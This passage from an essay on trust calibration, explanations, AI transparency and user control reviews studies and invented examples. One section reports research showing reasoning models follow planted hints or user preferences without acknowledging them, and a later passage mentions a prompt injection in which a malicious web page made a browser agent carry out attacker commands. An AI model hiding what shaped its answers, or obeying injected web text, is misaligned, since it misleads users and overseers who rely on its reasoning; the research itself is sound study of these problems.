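Both figures exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Here is an invented example with 100 decisions.

| Before the advice | Cases | What the person does | Correct at the end |
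| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person wrong, AI right | 40 | Switches in 30 | 30 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 8 | 8 |
| Both right | 35 | Keeps the answer | 35 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Stays wrong | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. The person alone would have scored 55 and the AI alone 75, and together they score 73. A company could truthfully advertise an 18-point improvement, but the pair fails Schemmer and colleagues' strict test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

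The person lost 10 points by refusing correct advice and 12 by giving in to wrong advice, for a score of 73. Accepting all the advice would score 75, so a designer could gain at most two points by only making the AI more persuasive. If the person held firm in 11 of the 20 disagreements where the AI was wrong, instead of 8, the pair would score 76. The person has some ability to tell good advice from bad. They followed the AI in 42 of the 60 disagreements, and following it in 42 chosen at random would have scored about 69.

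Experiments find that people both reject correct AI advice and accept wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in only 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%, so underuse was the larger problem. However, the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time, which means ignoring its advice was not unreasonable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in only about 40% of cases.

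One reason to report how often people adopt correct advice separately from how often they resist wrong advice is that the same feature can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to adopt correct advice than people who saw explanations without them. They were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

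Other measures are also in use, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports limited consensus on which are valid across domains. Both figures also fit chatbots imperfectly, since they require a first answer from the person, and people often turn to a chatbot because they don't have one.

### Does the standing notice work?

In consumer products, the most visible attempt to calibrate trust is the fixed warning near the text box. According to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, OpenAI first warned of inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts", and later told users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should "consider checking important information". A more recent version ends "Check important info". The warning has become shorter and no longer mentions people, places or facts, which was its only hint about where errors occur.

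Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that recent wording in a randomised trial. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. Some students also saw the notice, displayed prominently. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't see it.

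This trial directly tested a real product's wording, but its result is inconclusive. The plausible effects range from halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them. With or without the warning, the students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people give advice in comparable experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. And because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial couldn't show whether a notice helps people reject wrong advice specifically. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers were ineffective, but it relies on self-reported ratings from 52 mostly young and highly educated people and did not check whether they had read the disclaimer.

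The notice may achieve little because it tells people what they already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council. In the survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said that they check its output at least some of the time, which is probably an overestimate, since people tend to overstate their good habits. Respondents disliked general warnings and reacted better to guidance on checking results.

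A fuller warning has more effect, but not exactly the effect its designers want. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on health information with 500 people. One group saw only the standard notice. The other four worked through cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation. In some groups the risks were specific to health, and in some the cards also explained how language models produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations.

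The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Average confidence about when to use a chatbot fell slightly, from 3.97 to 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who dislike analytical thinking. Preferences shifted from chatbots towards ordinary search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

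The cards may correct excessive trust, as Zhou and colleagues say, especially since the people who understood language models least also trusted them most. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone became better at rejecting wrong answers, and a general drop in trust also makes people doubt correct ones. Every group saw some kind of notice, so the experiment can't show what effect the standard line has. Participants were also paid to go through the cards, with a five-second delay on each, so they gave them more attention than most customers would.

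The wider evidence on general warnings is weak and mixed. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work in which persistent disclaimers reduced over-reliance, though the effects varied by task and user. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. In one study, they helped people in three domains detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately. This evidence suggests that a company that knows its model often gets dosages wrong should say so when someone asks about a dosage.

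### Doubt, confidence and sources inside the answer

A signal attached to a single answer can help in a way that a fixed notice can't, provided it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which showing a system's uncertainty calibrated trust and reduced over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers matched a language model's explanations to its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how accurate the model was. This matching is important because hedges on every sentence are no more informative than a fixed notice.

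Highlighting the uncertain words in a model's output has also changed people's behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that organisations will readily adopt this highlighting, which seems plausible for products whose appeal depends on sounding competent.

Confident writing encourages users to trust a system more than its reliability justifies. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), users mistake fluency and length for accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that flattery can add to this, since an answer that agrees with the user's beliefs can seem more accurate than it is.

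Training does not make people immune to bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. Because both groups could consult ChatGPT, the trial doesn't show whether the physicians given flawed suggestions would have done better with no AI at all.

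Links to sources make answers easier to check. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) makes the same point about fabricated references, and adds that trust usually falls once people check them. Links therefore help mainly the users who open them. A company can count how many do, and that would be a better measure of calibration than a satisfaction score. Some studies now collect such data. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, logs whether participants follow the model's links or search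 the internet themselves.

### Making people think first

Some designers slow users down on purpose, a technique known as design friction. It has a precedent in older work on AI advice, where requiring people to reason about a problem before they saw the AI's recommendation could reduce their reliance on wrong recommendations, but often made the system harder to use.

Chen and Gero compared six frictions in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (August 2026). Each of their 24 participants wrote eight short texts: one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. After each text, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Texts written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.00.

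| Friction | What changes for the user | Rise in ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with questions | +2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | +1.92 |
| Less is More | Replies contain one sentence | +1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before seeing the chatbot's | +1.04 |
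| Hold Reveal | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | +1.00 |

All six frictions also increased workload and time. The ordinary chatbot took a little over three minutes per text, and the slowest friction more than doubled that. Writing without AI took less time on average than any of the frictions and produced the strongest sense of ownership (+2.71).

Some participants got around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. The writing topics needed no factual knowledge, and the study did not measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, so its results are evidence of how involved participants were and only indirectly of how well they calibrated their trust.

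A larger experiment from Google DeepMind found a form of friction that reduced copying from the AI without significantly lengthening the session. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week. In one group, the chatbot at first acted only as a tutor, using a "Guided Learning" mode from Google's Gemini, and offered to write text once the user had stated a position and a supporting argument. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of this group's essays, compared with 47% for people who had a standard chatbot throughout. The group that started with the tutor also reported more effort.

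Su and colleagues also tested whether a delay alone would reduce copied text. A further group could use the full chatbot only after a matched delay, regardless of what they had written by then, and AI text made up 25% of their essays. The delay therefore seems to have been enough to reduce copying, although more than a third of this group finished without ever getting the full chatbot. However, the people who had to state an argument asked the AI more questions.

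Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without AI help. Half of the passages contained planted errors. Those who had earned access by writing were faster than the other two chatbot groups and about as accurate at spotting errors. Across the whole experiment, people correctly flagged only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages (49%), even though they had the source summaries in front of them and no time limit. This result is worrying for any product whose safety depends on users checking important information.

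### When overriding does harm

The more accurate a system becomes, the more often a person who overrides it will be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues cite an older argument that a person who is right 50% of the time should always follow automation that is right 99% of the time. They accept this when the AI does better on average and its errors have no pattern that a person could detect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the question of whether an AI that outperforms people should work alone.

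In the invented example, the pair falls further behind the AI as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's score rises from 75 to 95, while the person still scores 55 and relies on advice exactly as before. Suppose also that, in 100 cases, only the person is right in three, only the AI in 43, both in 52 and neither in two. The pair now scores about 85, which is ten points below the AI alone, compared with two points before. Even someone who rejected the AI's advice in all three cases where only the person was right would have to accept it in more than 93% of the 43 cases where only the AI was right to outscore the AI.

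Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from a medical study. Members of the public assisted by leading models identified medical conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Overriding the models may be only part of the reason, since people can also describe their symptoms badly.

The objection is sound against the idea that scepticism is always good, but much weaker against calibration, which means almost always following a system that is almost always right. From the beginning, Lee and See were concerned with disuse (relying on automation too little) as well as misuse (relying on it too much).

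Average accuracy can still mislead users of a general-purpose assistant, which may be excellent at one task and poor at the next. The scores above also count every error equally, though one missed cancer matters more than many misspelt names. Checking an answer is also different from overriding it, because someone who looks up a dose in a reference work and follows whichever answer has better support loses only a little time when the AI was right. To decide when checking is worth the time, people need to know how often the system is right about the kind of question they are asking.

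## Explaining the system to users and to the public

How often a system is right is one of several things people mean when they ask for transparency. The word covers three kinds of information, and different people need each of them:

- Why the system produced a particular output. A doctor looking at a flagged scan needs this, and so does a rejected loan applicant who wants to contest the decision.
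- What the system can do, and how well. Users need this before they rely on a product, and organisations need it before they buy one.
- How the company built and tested the system. Few users will ever read this. Regulators, researchers, journalists and expert buyers need it to check the company's claims.

A company can do well on one kind of transparency and badly on another. A chatbot may display pages of reasoning with every answer while its maker publishes nothing about the training data, and a thorough technical report won't explain to a loan applicant why they were rejected. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, therefore ask what companies should publish, for whom, and for which decisions. They discuss Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which helps governments, security teams and other developers spot similar threats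 but is little use to someone wondering whether to believe a chatbot's tax advice.

### What people need from an explanation

In the 2019 evaluation of 20 products, the products often gave no explanation where participants could imagine a useful one. Researchers have since written a great deal about what explanations products should give. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, searched two databases for papers published before November 2023 and narrowed 592 results to 35 papers. They drew 330 principles from these papers and sorted them into 43 types. A second coder who hadn't seen the first sorting agreed with it reasonably well (kappa 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

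The largest group, with 137 principles, is mostly about what an explanation should contain. For example, a hypothetical hospital tool that followed these principles when warning that a patient is likely to deteriorate would show which measurements counted most, what value would have changed the prediction, how the patient resembles earlier ones, and how certain the prediction is. Another 88 principles describe qualities such as being adaptable, simple, traceable and open to follow-up questions. Another 54 are about the people involved, including what they already know and which biases they are prone to. The remaining 51 cover the design process, including nine on asking whether the task needs an explanation at all.

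The OECD's conflict between full and simple explanations also applies here, and designers are supposed to combine several types of explanation without overwhelming anyone. They can show a short reason first and let users ask for more. What counts as short enough depends on the reader and the task, which helps explain why Hughes and colleagues define human-centred explainable AI as a design process rather than a technique.

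The number of principles in each category is a poor guide to importance, because one paper supplied 42 of the 330 principles and 15 of the 35 papers come from healthcare. Still, strikingly few principles, only eight, fall under accuracy, which includes whether an explanation is true to the underlying model. An explanation can be short, well tailored and interactive but still be wrong about why the system did what it did.

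### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. Suppose a chatbot says it recommends a hotel for its central location, but it would have recommended whichever hotel came first in the search results. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the user can't tell this from the text.

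An explanation needs to be faithful to how the model reached its output when the reader wants to know the cause, for example whether an applicant's address affected a loan decision or whether the user's own opinion affected the answer. Faithfulness doesn't matter when a chatbot writes out a mathematical proof, because the reader can check the proof without knowing how the model arrived at it.

Most current tests look at the chain of thought (CoT), the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful CoT. The text must be sufficient to determine the answer. It must be complete, meaning that it includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer. And it must be necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. The last condition is meant to catch rationalisation after the fact, where the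 text fits the answer but the model took the answer straight from the prompt.

The usual test plants a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version:

1. The researchers pick open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. They ask each question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. A second model reads the chain of thought in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

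If the model switches its answer in 40 cases and the text acknowledges the hint in ten of them, the score is 25%. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

Newer results are more mixed. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests of eleven models from October. Every model sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, but the rate varied about tenfold between models. When using the hint required some computation, the models rarely left it unmentioned, probably because a model can copy an answer without writing anything down but has to work through a computation in the text, where a reader can see it. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which used these harder hints without mentioning them 17 percentage points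 more often than its baseline.

That is reassuring for anyone who monitors models for complicated misbehaviour, but less so for ordinary users, because the influences they would most like to know about, such as their own stated opinion or the order of search results, are simple.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) applied a stricter test to fifteen models in August. A model's reasoning text could pass older tests by mentioning a user's preference once and then arguing for the preferred answer. The new test checks whether the text states an intention to tailor the answer to that preference. The texts stated this intention more often when the preference was explicit than when it was implied, and more often when it came from the user's message than from material returned by a tool. If this holds for commercial assistants that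 look up stored facts about a user, the reasoning they display will be least informative about the tailoring that the user would find hardest to notice.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". It also describes chains of thought that contain nothing false but leave out an important part of the decision. *Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit the hotel example. The tester changes the factor that the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the answer changes to match. If the tester changes the hotel's location to the edge of town and the chatbot still recommends it, location was not the reason for the recommendation.

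Long reasoning isn't a sign of careful reasoning either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence from Boppana and colleagues that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

Many products also don't show the full reasoning text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, of which ten showed detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning and six showed only summarised reasoning. A summary can leave out an influence that the full text mentions, so a good test result for the full text doesn't carry over to the summary. On this evidence, displayed reasoning is useful for finding mistakes in the steps, but a company claims too much if it presents it as the reason for an answer.

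### What AI companies publish

Users can't inspect training data or repeat safety tests, so researchers score companies on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (data, computing power, labour), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers scored each company on one main model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4, so the results describe mid-2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two scorers marked each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

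The average score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The three most transparent companies sell mainly to businesses. People who use the best-known consumer chatbots therefore have less public information about them than IBM's corporate customers have about IBM's model.

Companies publish rules for users more readily than evidence about their own models. All 13 companies disclose which uses they permit and prohibit. Twelve publish tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Even the published capability scores are hard to interpret, because a model may have seen the answers in training and no company adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with the training data.

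The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in the latest results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents the fall as companies growing less transparent, but the figures don't establish that, because both the indicators and the mix of companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. Stanford University (2025) mentions the new criteria in its announcement.

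Other results in the study are better evidence of a decline. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, even though more companies were approached. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not for its 2025 model.

The AI Agent Index covers finished products, which matters because a model that is safe in a chat window can become unsafe once it can browse, buy things and edit files. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent as of the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents' behaviour or give overall scores. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation (56%).

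Agents for business workflows were missing the most safety information (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with some public information on all eight safety items. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had some on one item. Only four of the 30 agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

In 2025, security researchers discovered that text on a malicious web page could make Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, carry out an attacker's commands. A safety report on the language model inside Comet might not have covered this vulnerability, and Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing.

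The 2024 edition of the index used different criteria and covered more systems in less depth, so the two editions' numbers can't be compared to show a trend. Both editions found safety poorly documented. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* likewise reports plentiful information on what agents can do but missing evidence on safety.

### Medical devices with regulatory clearance

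We might expect medical devices to do better, because manufacturers must submit evidence to a regulator before selling them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each AI device it clears. For the August 2026 study *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues retrieved 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025. They used software to search for keywords such as "fairness" and "interpretability", and also checked summaries that contained none. They excluded 586 that had no relevant evidence. A team of seven then judged whether each of the remaining 519 gave real evidence on six principles or only mentioned them in passing.

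| Principle | Examples of what counted as evidence | Share of the 519 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of noisy or missing data | 57.6% |
| Universality | Validation at several institutions or on external data | 33.5% |
| Usability | Usability tests, clinicians' feedback, fit with clinical work | 26.2% |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups of patients, steps to reduce bias | 25.0% |
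| Traceability | Logs, records of where data and models came from | 8.3% |
| Explainability | Highlighted image regions, influence of each input | 3.5% |

No summary had evidence on all six principles, and 128 had none on any. The percentages also overstate how common such evidence is, because they leave out the 586 summaries that the researchers had already excluded for lack of evidence. Across all 1,105 summaries, the share with evidence falls to about 27% for robustness and 1.6% for explainability.

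The usability figure may be too high for another reason. The team meant to separate AI-specific evidence from routine compliance with a general usability standard, but they report that much of the usability evidence showed routine compliance.

Between 2021 and 2025, the share of summaries reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, while the share reporting on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The odds that a summary covered at least three principles did not clearly change from year to year. Salih and colleagues think robustness is the best-reported principle because it fits what regulators have traditionally asked for and is relatively easy to measure. There is less agreement on how to validate an explanation or show that it helps a clinician.

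Some of the explainability gap may be harmless. If a device outlines an organ on a scan, a radiologist can compare the outline with the image, and an explanation might add little. A missing explanation is more troubling when a device gives only a risk score. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of device, so it can't show how many devices should have had an explanation but didn't.

### Missing reports and missing work

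When researchers find nothing about a safety test, the company may have skipped it or run it without publishing the results. Salih and colleagues saw only the public summaries, not the manufacturers' full submissions to the FDA, which are confidential. They warn that missing evidence doesn't prove that a device fails a principle. Staufer and colleagues mark this distinction in their data, using "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that the agent lacks the feature.

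Unreported work is probably common. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index began asking companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of this described past work, such as how much computing power they had used in training. In 2025, scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their first marks and replied. The companies had given the researchers more information in those weeks without changing their models.

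Conversely, a company can get credit for work that outsiders can't assess. HubSpot reports that its Breeze agents underwent penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but gives neither the method nor the results. Under the FDA study's yes-or-no coding, a cursory analysis of patient subgroups likewise counts the same as a careful one.

So these studies are strong evidence that outsiders can't verify much, but weak evidence about how much testing companies do. A hospital choosing between two devices may not care whether a manufacturer skipped tests or just didn't publish them, because it can't consider results it can't see. The difference matters more to a regulator, who can require companies to publish tests they have already done, but must require the tests themselves if companies haven't done them.

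### Reasons for withholding information

Explanations can overwhelm people on a screen, and Hughes and colleagues found several principles that warn against giving users too much information at once. That doesn't justify withholding technical evidence from people who want it, because a company can put one sentence beside an answer, offer more detail to those who ask, and publish its test methods elsewhere.

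Gaming is a more serious worry, and it extends beyond search rankings. A developer could train a model on published test questions to raise its score. Companies can avoid much of this by giving independent evaluators access to confidential tests and publishing the findings. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index name the outside parties they contract to evaluate risks.

Security also justifies some secrecy, since a precise description of a product's defences helps attackers, but companies can take this argument too far. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both publish enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that disclosure. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security.

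Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. Companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage, and rivals could learn something about their methods from the details. Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, reply that companies already track how much computing power they use and should have to publish it, especially when their leaders promise openness. Publishing figures they already have would take little effort, but it could still help competitors.

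IBM's 95 points show that a company can publish nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company that spends far more on a model has more to lose by helping its rivals. A single figure for total computing power would reveal much less than a full account of the training method, so the case for keeping that figure secret is weaker.

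The last reason companies withhold information is legal risk. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data sources, and that reporting a model's risks could expose companies to claims from people it harms. Their silence is understandable, but legal risk is a poor reason for the public to accept it, because the people who would gain most from the information include those with a claim against the company. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to fill this gap, and lawmakers in the EU and California have begun to require some disclosure.

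## User control over actions and personal data

Disclosure is of little use to people who can't act on it. Someone who learns that an assistant reads their email, or that a company trains models on their chats, may want to stop it. User control therefore covers both what a system does and what its maker does with personal data.

### Automation and control together

Shneiderman's two-axis model depends on the claim that one product can have a lot of automation and a lot of human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands and poor light, while the user sees a preview on the screen and decides when to take the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct the mistake by tapping the screen.

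Shneiderman also compares four designs for a device that gives hospital patients pain relief:

- A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control.
- An automated version chooses doses from sensor data, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.
- A manual version lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
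- The preferred version keeps the trigger, but the machine works out a suitable dose for that patient and explains any limits, while hospital staff monitor all the devices.

Control and automation can coexist in the last design because they apply to different decisions. The patient decides when the pain is bad enough, which nobody else can know, and the machine calculates the dose. Any single decision still involves a trade-off between control and automation, since either the patient or the machine ultimately sets the dose. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and automation for particular tasks. Without them, almost any company can claim that its product offers high control by pointing to the decisions it leaves to the user.

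One objection is that full autonomy sometimes serves people better. Shneiderman accepts this for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which, like airbags, have to act before anyone could intervene. The objection is harder to answer when there is time to intervene but the person would add nothing. Lifts once had human operators, but passengers now choose a floor and the machine controls the doors, brakes and scheduling. Few would want a person to do those jobs again. Shneiderman's model allows tasks to move towards full automation as their conditions become standardised, but it includes no rule for deciding when a task is ready.

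Zhu and colleagues answer the same objection by arguing that autonomy should depend on context, and that an agent is more useful in risky or ambiguous tasks if it can hand over control or ask for confirmation. They cite a study in which giving an agent more autonomy in morally significant decisions reduced people's trust and sense of control. This is evidence about what people accept, but an autonomous system could still produce better results. The case for full autonomy is strongest where the goal is clear, the system is more reliable than the person, and mistakes are easy to fix.

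Users can also have formal control over a system without being able to exercise it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before traders have time to react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman adds that market managers can often repair the damage from such crashes if they have adequate logs of the trades.

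*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that a person can have the final say over whether to use something an AI made and still not control what that thing does. For example, a user might approve a script that tidies a folder without being able to tell that it also deletes the backups.

### When a system should act unasked

An assistant that acts without a command has to guess whether the user wants its help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out how sure the assistant should be before acting. Its test system, LookOut, read messages that the user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment for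 the user to edit.

The rule compares the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *B* be how much better acting is than doing nothing if they want it, and *L* how much worse it is if they don't. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so the system should act only if

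*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to *p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the user, a wanted action +1 and an unwanted one −3. Then *B* is 1, *L* is 3 and the threshold is 3/4, or 75%, so an assistant that is 70% sure the user wants the action should wait.

Horvitz counts only value to the user. As an illustration that goes beyond Horvitz's argument, suppose the provider gains 1 whenever the assistant acts, perhaps because usage figures rise, and adds this to the user's value. A wanted action now counts as +2 and an unwanted one as −2, so the threshold for acting falls to 0.50. Between 0.50 and 0.75, the assistant acts even though the user loses on average, and to the user it just seems to act a little too often. In 100 cases with a 0.60 probability that the action is wanted, the user gains 60 from wanted actions and loses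 120 from unwanted ones, while the provider gains 100.

Horvitz's third option is to ask the user. Suppose a question reduces the user's benefit by 0.2 because it takes time and attention, and the user always answers correctly. In the invented case, the assistant should then do nothing below a probability of 0.20, ask between 0.20 and about 0.93, and act without asking only above that. If the provider again counts its own gain of 1, these thresholds fall to 0.10 and 0.90. The assistant then acts without asking slightly more often, and it also asks more questions about things the user probably doesn't want.

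The rule depends on the accuracy of its estimates. If the user wants the action in only 60% of the cases where the assistant estimates an 80% probability, the assistant will act too often even with a well-chosen threshold. The costs also vary with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when there is plenty of screen space. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds, which gave them finer control than an on/off switch.

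### Defaults, suggestions and permission requests

Horvitz's rule helps explain why undo matters. If an undo button cut the harm of an unwanted action from 3 to 0.5, the confidence threshold in the invented case would fall from 0.75 to about 0.33, and an assistant could reasonably reformat a draft even when unsure that the user wanted it. For an unrecoverable payment, the harm might be 99, and the assistant should be 99% sure before acting. A stop button does less than undo, because it helps only if the user notices the problem while the agent is still working.

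Reversible actions are also among Shneiderman's design principles, along with a continuous display of what is happening and a report when the task is complete. An agent that works in the background for an hour and then sends emails can easily violate the principles of reversibility and continuous display.

When a company switches on an assistant for all its customers, *p* becomes the share of them who want it. For the company to switch it on, that share should exceed three quarters at the invented values. A prominent off switch would reduce the harm from a wrong default, but only for people who use it. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that most people leave defaults alone, particularly when a setting affects something they can't see in the interface. A company therefore can't assume that everyone who leaves an assistant switched on wants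 it.

Unsolicited suggestions distract users even when they ignore them. Zhu and colleagues recommend that agents respond by default rather than initiate, because users tolerate non-urgent interruptions poorly. In one study they cite, people listened to music accompanied by an agent. A high level of guidance made them more self-aware, but they found it less useful. In another study, users' trust fell less when agents failed to act than when they acted wrongly. This is consistent with the larger penalty for unwanted actions in the invented case.

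LookOut could also wait longer before offering help with a long message, because people wanted more time in those cases. If the user did not answer its question, it apologised and disappeared.

Permission requests matter more, because an agent may be about to spend money or delete files. They protect users who read them, but if 49 of an agent's 50 requests in a day are harmless, the user can get into the habit of approving them without reading carefully. Even people who are trying to find mistakes miss many of them. In Google DeepMind's essay experiment, participants missed about half of the flawed passages.

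Judging a command differs from judging a paragraph, but that figure is reasonable to try in the invented case. If users approve half of the unwanted actions an agent proposes, asking is better than doing nothing only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.68, compared with 0.20 if users always answer correctly. A company that assumes careful answers will therefore ask too often, and the extra requests may make users answer even less carefully.

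Some protections work even when no one is paying attention. Shneiderman describes interlocks, such as the one that lets pilots engage reverse thrust only when a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. A spending limit or a locked folder could restrict an AI agent in the same way. With such limits in place, the company could reserve permission requests for the few actions that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse.

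The evidence on whether people can use the controls they have is discouraging. In the 2019 evaluation of 20 products, providing global controls was among the guidelines that products broke most often. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that chatbot users' satisfaction exceeded their sense of control by 0.72 standard deviations, a medium-to-large gap. Users could check, refine and correct answers, but this didn't make them feel in charge. How much they trusted and checked the chatbot explained little of the gap.

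*Verification Without Distrust* suggests that users' interventions have no lasting effect, as when a chatbot repeats a mistake in the session after a user corrected it. This is plausible, but the study infers it from what its other measures did not explain. The size of the gap also calls for caution, since people may rate a useful product higher than their own influence over it. A more direct test would be to make users' corrections persist and see whether their sense of control rises.

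*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) examined control over longer periods, using about 75 hours of conversation across some 192 sessions. In interviews, the researchers gradually showed participants the chatbot's hidden instructions and what it had recorded about them. The study recommends that a chatbot tell people how much initiative it is taking and what it remembers, and let them adjust both within the conversation.

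### Training on chats, retention and memory

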